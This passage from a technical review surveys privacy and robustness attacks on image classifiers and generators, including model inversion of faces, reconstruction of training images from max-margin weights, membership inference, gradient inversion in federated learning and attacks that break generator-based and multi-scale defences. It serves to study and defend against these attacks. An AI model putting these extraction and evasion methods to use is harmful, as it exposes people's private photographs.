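A plausible reason is that a network has low robust accuracy if one faint pattern can change its answer, whatever else it has learned. Leakage depends on whether the network has also learned visible facial features. Trap-MID adds hidden triggers, but the visible features can remain alongside them, so fragility alone does not make a network private.

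The alignment score predicted leakage much less well than robust accuracy did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 networks. On FaceScrub, NegLS scored higher than the undefended ResNet-152 (0.216 against 0.144) but leaked only 10.5% under standard PPA. Trap-MID scored 0.011, even though the strongest attack later reached 87.3% against it. Smith and colleagues point out that the score describes the gradients along the path of one attack, so it can miss information that another attack would find.

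The strongest evidence for a tradeoff comes from networks trained to be more fragile than ordinary ones. This anti-adversarial training greatly reduced leakage and withstood the adapted versions of PPA. The evidence that robust networks leak more than ordinary ones is weaker. Mejia and colleagues' pictures support that claim for searches over pixels, but for searches over a generator's codes the evidence comes mainly from the robust evaluation model.

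The same three researchers at Dartmouth College wrote both 2026 papers, and most of their experiments use celebrity faces. Smith and colleagues list the first as a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but publication doesn't show that another group can reproduce the results. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023), from another group, compares an undefended classifier with one defended against adversarial examples. Its attack uses adversarial examples as extra material, and the paper argues that they are harder to find when the classifier is defended. Robustness might therefore hinder this type of inversion attack even if it helps one that follows the input gradient.

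### Membership inference and differential privacy

Robustness may affect other kinds of leakage for different reasons. In membership inference, the attacker already has a photograph and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Torp and colleagues cite two studies of this attack. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that robust networks were often vulnerable to it, and Hayes (2020) examined how the risk depends on perturbation size and training set size.

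Membership inference exploits differences between a network's behaviour on training images and on new ones. Mejia and colleagues' robust network was right on 99.7% of training images but only 78.5% of validation images, a gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 11 for an ordinary network of the same design. A larger gap can reveal which images were used in training, even if model inversion recovers no recognisable picture.

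Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. If privacy always reduced robustness, training with this guarantee should make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Torp and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which it could do so, and a later analysis by Zhang and Bu (2023), who found that differentially private networks can also be robust. Because the guarantee protects individual examples, a network that satisfies it may still learn what Alice looks like from features that many of her photographs share.

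## Recovering exact training examples from the weights

Recovering a particular training photograph, rather than a likeness of the person, requires an equation that relates the trained weights to the individual training images. Such an equation exists for some networks, and it also gives an adversarial direction. It therefore connects privacy with robustness through the weights, without any search over inputs.

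### The max-margin conditions

To simplify the mathematics, suppose the firm trains a network that only decides whether to admit someone to a laboratory. Its single output f(x) is positive for "admit" and negative for "refuse". Each training photograph xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for a person with access and −1 for a person without. The symbol θ stands for all the weights.

The equation holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, is homogeneous if it has no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. Such a network can include convolutional layers, but the ResNets in earlier sections do not qualify because they have skip connections.

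Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) studied such networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They used the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. Once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training image correctly, the weights keep growing, but the proportions between them settle. Up to an overall scale, the final weights satisfy the first-order conditions of a max-margin problem:

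minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the method of Lagrange multipliers to inequalities. They require a multiplier λᵢ for each image such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ · (gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to θ)

λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1

The weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training image. Only images on the margin, where yᵢ f(xᵢ) is exactly 1, contribute to the sum.

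A single training step shows roughly why. With the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), which leads to the same result, each step changes the weights by

η Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) yᵢ · (gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to θ)

where η is the step size. An image with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a value of 10. As the outputs grow, the images with the smallest values dominate the sum, and the random starting weights become negligible.

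The theorem describes a limit that training may approach very slowly. Vardi notes that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the final direction generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A network can also satisfy the conditions without being even a local optimum of the max-margin problem.

### Training images inside the input gradient

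A two-layer ReLU network has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is its bias and vⱼ its outgoing weight. If neuron j is active on image xᵢ, the derivative of f(xᵢ) with respect to wⱼ is vⱼxᵢ. If the neuron is inactive, the derivative is zero. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive one (exactly on the threshold, it can take any value between). The condition on θ then gives

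wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

so the incoming weights of every neuron are a linear combination of training images. The input gradient at a new image x is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the neurons active at x. Substituting the expression for wⱼ gives

input gradient at x = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ cᵢ(x) xᵢ

where cᵢ(x) is the sum of vⱼ²sᵢⱼ over the neurons active at x. Since cᵢ(x) is never negative, the gradient is a weighted sum of photographs of people with access, minus a weighted sum of photographs of people without it. The earlier softmax regression, whose weights are sums of training photographs, is a similar case without a hidden layer.

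In deeper fully connected networks, the first-layer weights and the input gradient are still combinations of training images, but the signs of the coefficients no longer depend on the labels in such a simple way. In a convolutional network, each first-layer filter is a combination of small patches of training images.

These results are consistent with the noise-like gradients of ordinary classifiers, because a sum of hundreds of different photographs, some added and some subtracted, need not resemble any of them. An attacker must separate the sum into its parts to recover the photographs, but can use the sum as it is to change the network's answer.

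### One perturbation for every training image

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used the expression for wⱼ to prove that some networks are fragile. They assume that m training images of d numbers each all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. If p is the largest inner product between two images, ignoring its sign, m may be at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)). Each label must also cover at least a fixed fraction of the images. For every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the max-margin conditions, the vector

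z = η · (sum of the "admit" images − sum of the "refuse" images)

then changes the answer on every training image for a suitable η. Subtracting z from an "admit" image makes the output −1 or lower, and adding it to a "refuse" image makes the output at least 1. The length of z is of order √(d/m).

The proof relies on z's inner product with each wⱼ having the same sign as vⱼ, which holds because the images are nearly at right angles to each other. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every neuron that pushes the output towards "admit" and raises the input to every neuron that pushes it towards "refuse".

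Vardi and colleagues also proved that a much more robust network exists for the same data, and they compare two networks in an example. The training data are d images at exact right angles to one another, half with each label, and each image has its own neuron. In the robust network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and bias −1, so it is active only near its own image. In the fragile network, it has weights xⱼ/d and no bias, so each image lies on the activation threshold of all the other neurons. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on the training images. With d = 150,528, each image has length 388. A perturbation must have length at least 194 to change the robust network's answer, but one of length 2.83 can change the fragile network's output from 1 to −1.

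Training would favour the fragile network because the max-margin problem minimises ‖θ‖, which is smaller for that network. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so a fair comparison scales each neuron to make ‖θ‖ as small as possible. With this scaling, ‖θ‖² is about 776 for the fragile network and about 301,000 for the robust one (this calculation is not in the paper). Most of the difference comes from the biases that keep the robust network's neurons inactive on other images.

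With equal numbers of each label, the perturbation z points along the line between the average "admit" image and the average "refuse" image. In the example, those averages are only 2 apart, while any two individual images are about 549 apart. Averaging many dissimilar images leaves very little contrast, so an input gradient can point straight from one class average to the other and still give an adversarial direction.

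Since z depends only on the training images, it works against any two-layer network, of any width, that satisfies the conditions for those images. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of adversarial examples to fragile features that networks share. Here the shared direction comes from the training images.

Vardi and colleagues experimented with random vectors of d coordinates, with d between 100 and 1,000, and up to d^1.5 training examples, which is more than the theorem allows. Perturbing the examples along a single direction still changed the predicted labels of all those on the margin, with a perturbation size well below √d. At least 92% of the examples were on or near the margin. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made little difference. However, the training labels were also random, so the networks could not learn anything that would generalize to new data.

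### Networks that generalise but remain fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new examples. Their data form k clusters, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. In the laboratory door example, each cluster could be the photographs of one employee. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and the examples vary around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.

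With high probability over the choice of training set, every two-layer ReLU network that meets the max-margin conditions classifies almost all new examples correctly. But if each label covers a fixed fraction of the clusters, a single perturbation vector with length of order √(d/k) changes the network's output label on almost all of these examples. The vector is now a multiple of the sum of the "admit" centres minus the sum of the "refuse" centres. For the same data, Frei and colleagues construct an accurate network that withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

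The fragility comes from the solution that training selects, since both papers rule out overlapping classes and a lack of robust solutions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, by contrast, the best possible classifier was fragile because it relied on a faint but informative coordinate.

Portraits do not fit the assumptions well, because they share a great deal of structure and their pixel vectors are therefore not nearly orthogonal. The constants also make the condition on the number of clusters strict. At d = 150,528, it allows no clusters when the standard deviation is 1, and eight when the standard deviation is 0.1 and the centres are exactly orthogonal. The phenomenon may occur under weaker conditions than the proof requires, but the proof does not show that a real face classifier is fragile for this reason.

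### An activation function that changes the outcome

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clusters, scaled so that their centres have length 1 and lie at exact right angles. They argue that the neurons of an ordinary ReLU network learn only the average direction of each class, which is enough for accurate classification. They propose replacing the ReLU with

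max(0, wⱼ·x)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For larger p, a neuron responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. This should lead the neurons to learn the centres of individual clusters.

For K clusters, a classifier built from the class averages fails against perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. A classifier built from the individual centres, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations of up to nearly 0.71. No classifier could do much better, because 0.71 is half the distance between two centres.

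Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers that they wrote down by hand. They conjecture that training leads to these classifiers (with p of at least 3 for the robust one), and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report better robustness on real datasets. Their network is still homogeneous, so homogeneity alone does not make a trained network fragile.

If the conjecture holds, robust networks may be less private than ordinary ones. In the laboratory example, a neuron of the robust network would contain the average face of one employee, and anyone with the weights could display it as an image. Each neuron of the ordinary network would mix the faces of many people. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that networks relying on visible features reveal more.

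### Solving for the images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, treated the condition on θ as a set of equations for the training data. The attacker knows θ but not the images or the multipliers, and minimises

‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ · (gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to θ)‖² + 5 Σᵢ max(−λᵢ, 0) + R

over a whole set of candidate images xᵢ and multipliers λᵢ at once. The middle term penalises negative multipliers, and R penalises pixel values outside the permitted range. The attacker does not know the number of training images n, so the search uses at least 2n candidates, half with each label. Unlike in the common input objective, the quantity to match is the weights themselves, not an output such as "Alice".

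Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. Their search recovered all 20, with some noise, without any penalty R. Ordinary model inversion, which maximises or minimises the output, recovered seven of them.

They then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images. One network separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and the other separated odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. Training started from very small first-layer weights and took a million passes through the data. The networks classified all their training images correctly, but only 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images and 88.0% of new digits.

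Many reconstructions closely resembled particular training images, with some noise. The paper displays the best 45 for each network (9% of the training set) and refers to "dozens" without giving a total. The better reconstructions matched images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Model inversion on the same networks gave noisy or blurry pictures of a whole class. Displaying the first-layer weights was not enough either, since at most three or four of the 1,000 weight vectors resembled a training image.

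The way they selected these pictures makes the attack look more practical than it is. They ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates for 500 images. They then compared the candidates with the real training set, averaged the closest matches to each training image and ranked the results. An attacker without the training set could not do this. In the circle experiment, they could recognize false candidates by their small multipliers and discard them, but for the images they used the originals to find the successes. The experiment shows that the weights contain detailed information about individual images, but not that an attacker could tell which candidates are genuine.

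Later work extended the method to more than two classes and to transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on other data. If the firm kept a public network fixed and trained only a few new layers, the equations would describe the inputs to those layers. The attacker would then recover internal representations of photographs and still have to invert them into pictures. According to *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), all these reconstruction attacks remain limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

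### False datasets that satisfy the same equations

Haim and colleagues expected the equations to contain enough information because they outnumber the unknowns. Their CIFAR-10 network gives about 4.07 million equations, one per weight, while the unknowns for 500 images include about 1.54 million pixel values. They acknowledged that a unique solution wasn't guaranteed. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that there are infinitely many solutions without prior knowledge.

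Suppose two photographs have the same label and activate the same neurons of a two-layer network. Their contributions to the weights then depend only on λ₁ + λ₂ and λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂. Replacing both photographs with the weighted average

(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

and giving it the multiplier λ₁ + λ₂ leaves every equation satisfied. The reverse also works. An attacker's search could return x + aν and x − bν in place of a real photograph x, with multipliers λb/(a + b) and λa/(a + b), as long as both new images activate the same neurons and keep the label.

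Requiring the same active neurons normally limits how far the new images can move. The limit disappears if the training images do not span the whole space of possible images, because one can then choose ν at right angles to all of them. Every wⱼ is a combination of training images, so wⱼ·ν = 0, and moving along ν changes no neuron's input. The false images can therefore be arbitrarily far from the real ones and still lie on the margin. This situation is common. For example, 10,000 training photographs of 150,528 numbers each leave at least 140,528 independent directions for ν. The 20 points on the circle span their two-dimensional plane, so this construction does not apply to them, and their recovery does not contradict the theorem.

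In the unbounded case, an attacker may be able to reject the false dataset by using the known first-layer weights, which lie within the span of the training images. In the ideal case, the weights fill that span, and projecting x + aν and x − bν onto it gives x both times. The false dataset could have produced these weights only if its components along ν cancelled exactly in every neuron, and an attacker could reasonably assume that they did not. This method does not help against averages of real photographs, which already lie within the span.

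Refael and colleagues also tested the attack on a two-layer network trained on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1, starting the search from spheres of different radii. The final objective was always between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions were further from the real data when the starting radius was further from 1. An exact solution would have an objective of zero. Without the scale of the weights, it is hard to say how close 330 is to a solution, so these runs may partly reflect searches that got stuck.

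In a second test, they shifted all the pixels of the CIFAR-10 training images by a constant unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague characteristics of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed entirely. Much of the original attack's success therefore depended on knowing the permitted pixel range, even though this seems like trivial information.

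They suggest secretly shifting the pixel values as a defence but concede that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. The max-margin conditions also give bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ, so shifting every pixel by c adds c·bⱼ to every entry of wⱼ. An attacker might therefore find c by comparing weights with biases across many neurons, though this would need testing.

The two groups also differ on the effect of longer training. Refael and colleagues conclude that networks closer to the max-margin conditions are harder to attack, because the guaranteed distance between real and false images grows, but Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both can be right, because the theorem describes which false solutions exist, not how often a search that starts in the right pixel range ends at one.

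### Using the equations to test membership

Most of the ambiguity disappears in membership inference, because the attacker can compute the gradients of the candidate images. Only the multipliers are unknown, so the problem is linear. It has at most one exact solution if the candidates' gradients are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more candidates than weights.

Golbari and colleagues built such a test. For each candidate image, they compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the correct class's score minus the highest other score. They then find the multipliers that make the weighted sum of these gradients best match θ, and treat a large multiplier as evidence that the image was in the training set. They do this separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and average the results, because an image outside the training set is unlikely to get a large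 multiplier in every block.

The targets were ResNet-18s, which the theory does not cover. In the main test on CIFAR-10, 25,000 of 80,000 candidates were training images. With the false alarm rate held at 0.01%, the method correctly identified 2.76% of the training images, or about 690, with five or six false alarms. LiRA, a leading attack that trains many reference networks, identified 0.55%. On CIFAR-100, the method identified 14.86% and LiRA 7.90%.

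These comparisons assume that the attacker does not know how the firm trained its network, what share of the candidates are training images, or which candidates come from other sources. When the attacker knew these things, LiRA did better than the max-margin method on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar images, with 7.59% against 3.67%. The max-margin method also needs the weights and a candidate pool that contains much of the training set. Still, its results are the best evidence that the max-margin equation remains informative for networks of practical design, even where nobody can solve it for unknown images.

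### Shared gradients in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one network without pooling their data. Each computes the gradient of the loss on its own photographs with respect to the weights and sends only that gradient to a server. An attacker who sees a shared gradient g can look for the photograph behind it by solving

minimise ‖(gradient of loss(x, y) with respect to θ) − g‖² + R(x) over x

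This is gradient inversion, and Haim and colleagues mention an early example, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), among attacks on collaborative training. Both that attack and the one by Haim and colleagues change an image until a gradient with respect to the weights matches a known quantity. In gradient inversion that quantity is g, which comes from one photograph or a small batch at one moment, whereas Haim and colleagues use the finished weights, which combine the effects of the entire training process.

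For a single photograph x and a fully connected first layer with biases, the attacker can calculate the photograph exactly, without a search. If δⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron j's bias bⱼ, the derivative with respect to its weights wⱼ is δⱼx, so dividing the weight derivatives by δⱼ gives x. For example, if the bias derivative is 0.02 and the weight derivative for a pixel is 0.01, that pixel is 0.5. This works for any neuron with a nonzero δⱼ, regardless of whether the network is robust or what label it gives the photograph.

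With a batch, the same division gives a different weighted average of the photographs for each neuron. The attacker then has to separate the photographs, as when reconstructing them from a trained network's weights, and an image prior can help. The privacy risk comes from sharing the gradient, so it can arise even before the network is trained.

### Memorised images in diffusion models

A diffusion model can reveal training images without any optimisation over inputs. The reason lies in its training task, which is to estimate the clean image behind a noisy one. Suppose the noisy image x′ is a training image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The estimate with the lowest average squared error on the training set is

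Σᵢ qᵢ xᵢ, with qᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x′ − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

This is also a weighted sum of training images. As σ falls, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to x′, so a model that performed the task perfectly on its training set would generate only copies. Real models do not reach this optimum, so they can generate new images, but they can come close to it for particular training images. An image that occurs many times in the training set counts many times in the sum, which makes copying it more likely.

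To extract such images, an attacker generates many samples from independent random noise and looks for near-identical results, since the samples should differ. An attacker who has suspected training images can also compare the samples with them directly. Refael and colleagues cite Somepalli and colleagues (2022) on replication in diffusion models and Carlini and colleagues (2023) on extracting training data from these models.

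Sampling images from a diffusion model and comparing them with its training photographs requires no target label, input gradient or access to the weights. A copied photograph is therefore strong evidence of memorisation in that model, but it gives little indication of whether the input gradient of a classifier trained on the same photographs would reveal them.

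## Techniques carried from one area to another

An attacker needs to know how a network's output changes with its input, whether to reconstruct a person's face or to disguise it. A method for finding this out in one case may therefore work in the other. Researchers have also carried over defences, image generators and ways of representing images, with mixed results.

### Finding a face from labels alone

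Research on adversarial examples had already produced decision-based attacks, which need only the network's labels. They typically start from an image that the network mislabels and move it towards the original photograph until it lies close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. Small random changes to the image there produce both labels about equally often. Averaging the changes that produce one of the labels gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.

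Kahla and colleagues adapted this idea to model inversion, basing their proof on that of the decision-based attack HopSkipJump. Their search, described earlier, moves away from the boundary instead, because they expect the most representative face to lie deep inside the class. For a code z, one step is

new z = z − (α/N) × (sum of u over the test points z + Ru that the network does not label "Alice")

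where u is a random direction, N is the number of test points, R is their distance from z and α sets the step size.

When an attack starts inside the class, the sum is empty if R is too small, so the sphere has to grow. An attack at the boundary avoids this problem. Kahla and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the average step approaches the direction of the true gradient as R grows. For a nonlinear classifier, this holds only up to a certain radius. Their experiment on 300 people from CelebA fits this pattern. Attack accuracy was 23.00% at the starting radius of 2.00 and 80.28% at 12.55, which the search reached for 71% of the targets. Accuracy was 70.49% among the 61 people for whom the search reached a radius of 16.31.

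The attack treats a sphere as inside the class if all its test points, normally 32, get the right label. This test is weak when the code has many dimensions. Suppose the code has 100 numbers and the boundary is flat. A sphere with a radius five times the distance to the boundary has about 2% of its surface outside the class, so all 32 points would fall inside about half the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The attack therefore finds a code that is far from the boundary in most directions but may be close to it in some.

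On CelebA, the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues reached an accuracy of 75.67%. Of two white-box attacks, KED-MI reached 82.00% and the attack from *The Secret Revealer* reached 32.00%. A black-box attack that uses confidence scores reached 1.67%. Anyone with more access could also run the label-only attack, so these differences must come partly from how well each attack searches. Kahla and colleagues suggest that the weaker white-box attack stops at sharp peaks, where one image scores highly but its neighbours do not. Their own attack and KED-MI both look for a whole neighbourhood with high scores.

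A successful attack took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries, which the firm could notice or limit. The attack also depended on suitable public photographs. When Kahla and colleagues trained the generator on FFHQ portraits instead of CelebA photographs of other people, accuracy fell to 46.00%.

*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also uses distance from the decision boundary. It estimates this distance using the target model's error rate, converts it into artificial confidence scores, and uses the scores to train a network that reconstructs images. *Unstoppable Attack* trains a diffusion model on public images, using the target model's labels as conditions, and then generates an image from random noise and the label "Alice". This method needs neither a boundary nor a search for each face. Label-only inversion can therefore work with or without techniques from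 decision-based attacks.

### Adversarial examples as training data for inversion

The black-box attack that scored 1.67% uses an inversion network, which is trained on public photographs to rebuild an image from the target model's confidence scores. Once trained, it needs no further search. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* notes that people can recognise many of its reconstructions but classifiers cannot. The proposed explanation is that training minimises the squared difference between pixels. The details that decide the class often vary little in brightness, so getting them wrong adds little to the total. For example, a reconstructed "3" can look like an "8".

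The paper adds a semantic loss during training, which is the cross-entropy between the original image's label and the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction. A black-box attacker cannot compute this loss's gradient through the target model, so the attacker first trains a substitute, or shadow model, to imitate the target.

The other change adds adversarial examples to the inversion network's training set. The attacker alters a public photograph slightly until the target model's scores change, and pairs the altered photograph with the new scores. The inversion network then trains on two nearly identical photographs with very different scores, so it has to learn which small details go with which scores. Adversarial training of a classifier instead pairs the altered photograph with its original label.

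The method also needed a new definition of success. The people in the public photographs are not among the target model's classes, so there is no correct label for the attack to change. The paper instead treats the set of k highest-scoring classes as the label. An alteration succeeds when none of the original top k classes remain in the new top k.

Adding the semantic loss raised attack accuracy from 12.4% to 20.4% against a classifier of 100 people from FaceScrub, and adding the adversarial examples as well raised it to 31.7%. On handwritten digits, the same two steps raised it from 72.5% to 90.4% and then to 94.1%. Without the semantic loss, the adversarial examples did not help. In one test, attack accuracy fell from 34.9% to 19.9% when the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target model rose from 81.7% to 96.6%.

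Some of the gain may consist of patterns that only classifiers detect. The average pixel error on FaceScrub rose from 0.203 to 0.240 as attack accuracy improved. When the target and shadow models were both ResNets, a ResNet evaluation model recognised 75.7% of the reconstructions, but a VGG recognised only 15.2% and a small convolutional network 12.3%. These figures should have been closer if the improvement lay mainly in facial features that any viewer could use.

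Robustness may not always hinder this attack. In the paper's test on digits, adversarial training against small changes could reduce leakage, but training against large changes could increase it. An attacker can also alter the photographs more heavily when targeting a robust model, because they are only training data and don't have to fool a person.

### Trapdoors for two kinds of search

A trapdoor is a weakness that a defender creates on purpose. The firm could add a secret pattern to training photographs of many employees and teach its network to label them all "Bob". An attacker looking for a small change that produces "Bob" would then tend to find something similar to the secret pattern, because it is an easy way to get that label. The firm knows which internal activations the pattern causes, so it can reject camera images that cause similar ones.

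Trap-MID, introduced in 2024, applies this idea to model inversion. It plants a trigger for every label, so a search for "Alice" can reach high confidence by reproducing her trigger instead of her face. But the defender can no longer detect the attack, because an attacker with the weights can run the whole search on a private copy without the defender seeing the images.

The diversion therefore has to protect Alice without a detector. For this to work, her trigger must remain easier to find than her features, whatever loss and learning rate the attacker chooses, and the attacker's generator must be able to produce something like the trigger. Adapted attacks later reached 87.3% accuracy against Trap-MID.

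### Cleaning an input with a generator

Model inversion uses a generator to keep the attacker's search among realistic images. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses one to make the classifier's input realistic. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, describe it as two steps:

1. Find the latent code z* that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², where x is the camera image and G is the generator.
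2. Classify G(z*) in place of x.

The defence starts with GAN inversion. It assumes that adversarial perturbations lie outside the set of realistic images, so the generator should reproduce Alice's face without the perturbation.

Attacking the complete system requires knowing how z* changes with x, but z* is the result of a search and has no simple formula. An earlier attack, BPDA, avoids the problem by calculating the gradient at the cleaned image G(z*) and applying it directly to x. Chen and colleagues instead approximate the derivative of z* with respect to x. After finding z*, they go back five steps in the search, repeat those steps, and differentiate through them.

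They tested both attacks on Defense-GAN with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s. The following table shows the average Euclidean change that each attack needed, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1:

| Numbers in the latent code | Chen and colleagues' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to BPDA's assumption that the adversarial image lies near the generator's range, which becomes less accurate as the code gets shorter. The projection P from the alignment score leads to a similar explanation. If the generator is roughly linear near z*, changing the input by δ changes the cleaned image by Pδ, so the correct gradient with respect to the input is Pg, where g is the gradient at the cleaned image. BPDA uses all of g, including a part that the cleaning removes. That part makes the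 perturbation larger without affecting the answer, and it is a larger share of g when the code is shorter.

The attack shows that testing with BPDA overestimated the defence's robustness, but the changes to the images were still substantial. A distance of 5.57 over 1,024 pixels means a typical change of 0.17 per pixel, or about 9% of the full brightness range. Chen and colleagues also found that some latent codes produce images outside the data distribution, or even images of classes absent from the generator's training data, so an input can be within the generator's range and still be unlike any real digit.

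Diffusion-based purification uses a diffusion model to clean an input before it is classified. It adds random noise to the input, then uses the model to remove the noise. The added noise can hide a perturbation in any single pixel but does not erase it from the image as a whole. For example, changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255, a standard limit in robustness tests, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each value also has a standard deviation of 0.25 along the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation is about seven standard deviations long. The defence works only if the denoising network removes the perturbation along with the noise, and an attacker can target that network too.

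An attack on diffusion-based purification has to differentiate through many denoising steps and allow for random noise that changes each time. Errors in this calculation can make the defence look stronger than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of research on robustness testing, reports that Kassis and colleagues linked failures of this defence to incorrect gradients. It also describes an open debate about whether the diffusion model really moves inputs towards clean data, and places an evaluation called DiffBreak on the sceptical side. *Auto-ART* is a secondary source that covers the subject only briefly, so it cannot establish how much robustness remains under a correct attack.

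### Adversarial examples that a generator can produce

If a generator can produce an adversarial example, cleaning with that generator may leave it almost unchanged. For one of the starting points of their attack, Chen and colleagues look for such an image. In terms of the firm's door, they solve

minimise ‖x − G(u)‖² + λ · max(0, score for Alice − score for Bob) over u

where x is a photograph of Alice, u is a latent code and the scores come from the defended system. The first term keeps the generated image close to the photograph, and the second disappears once the system prefers "Bob".

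Without the first term, the search can produce any image the generator can. It could turn Alice's head and change the lighting and her expression until the network classifies the image as Bob. The result might be very different from the original photograph pixel by pixel, but it would still fool only the network as long as people recognised Alice. If the search starts from a random code, there is no original photograph to measure a distance from.

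The limit ε was a substitute for human judgement, and it no longer works here. The definition has to use human judgement directly, so G(u) is an adversarial example if the network and a person label it differently. An attacker can keep the code close to one that produces Alice, or use a generator trained only on photographs of her, but neither method guarantees that the result still shows Alice. Chen and colleagues found unrealistic images within the generators' ranges, which is a reason for caution.

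By this definition, the false positives from model inversion are also adversarial examples that a generator can produce. An attacker who wanted to pass a stranger off as Alice could run the same search, hoping for a false positive.

### A multi-scale defence and its use for synthesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. Direct Ascent Synthesis later used its multi-resolution method. Small eye movements, which give a person many slightly different views of an object, partly inspired the defence. The classifier receives four copies of each image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, all scaled to the same size and altered by random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast.

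The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer and found that an attack on the final output hardly affected most of the others. If an attack made the network label a dog "car", the earlier layers still mostly indicated a dog. To combine these predictions, they introduced a procedure called CrossMax:

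1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate.
2. Subtract from each class the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win through one extreme prediction.
3. For each class, use the third-highest of the remaining scores across the layers.

They reported that three such networks combined had robust accuracies of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard had 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training raised the combined networks' accuracies to 78.13% and 51.28%. All these results are for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, tested with AutoAttack on between 128 and 512 images.

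Searches against the defended network also produced recognisable pictures, which they took as further support. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret.

The clearer pictures may have another cause, similar to the effect of the components in Direct Ascent Synthesis. Coarse patterns survive in all four copies of the image, while the finest survive only in the full-resolution copy. The gradient may therefore favour broad shapes whether or not the network has become robust, and an attacker can still use the fine patterns.

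For synthesis, Fort and Lakshminarayanan applied the multi-resolution idea to the image instead of the classifier, building the image from components at several resolutions. This let them use ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models without multi-scale input or CrossMax. They also used the components to make adversarial images that transferred to large vision-language models.

### The dispute over gradient masking

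A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients do not lead an attack towards them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe masking in the multi-scale network. Its loss changed so abruptly from point to point that ordinary gradient steps were unlikely to succeed. They also retrained the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original evaluation code found one in only 60% of cases.

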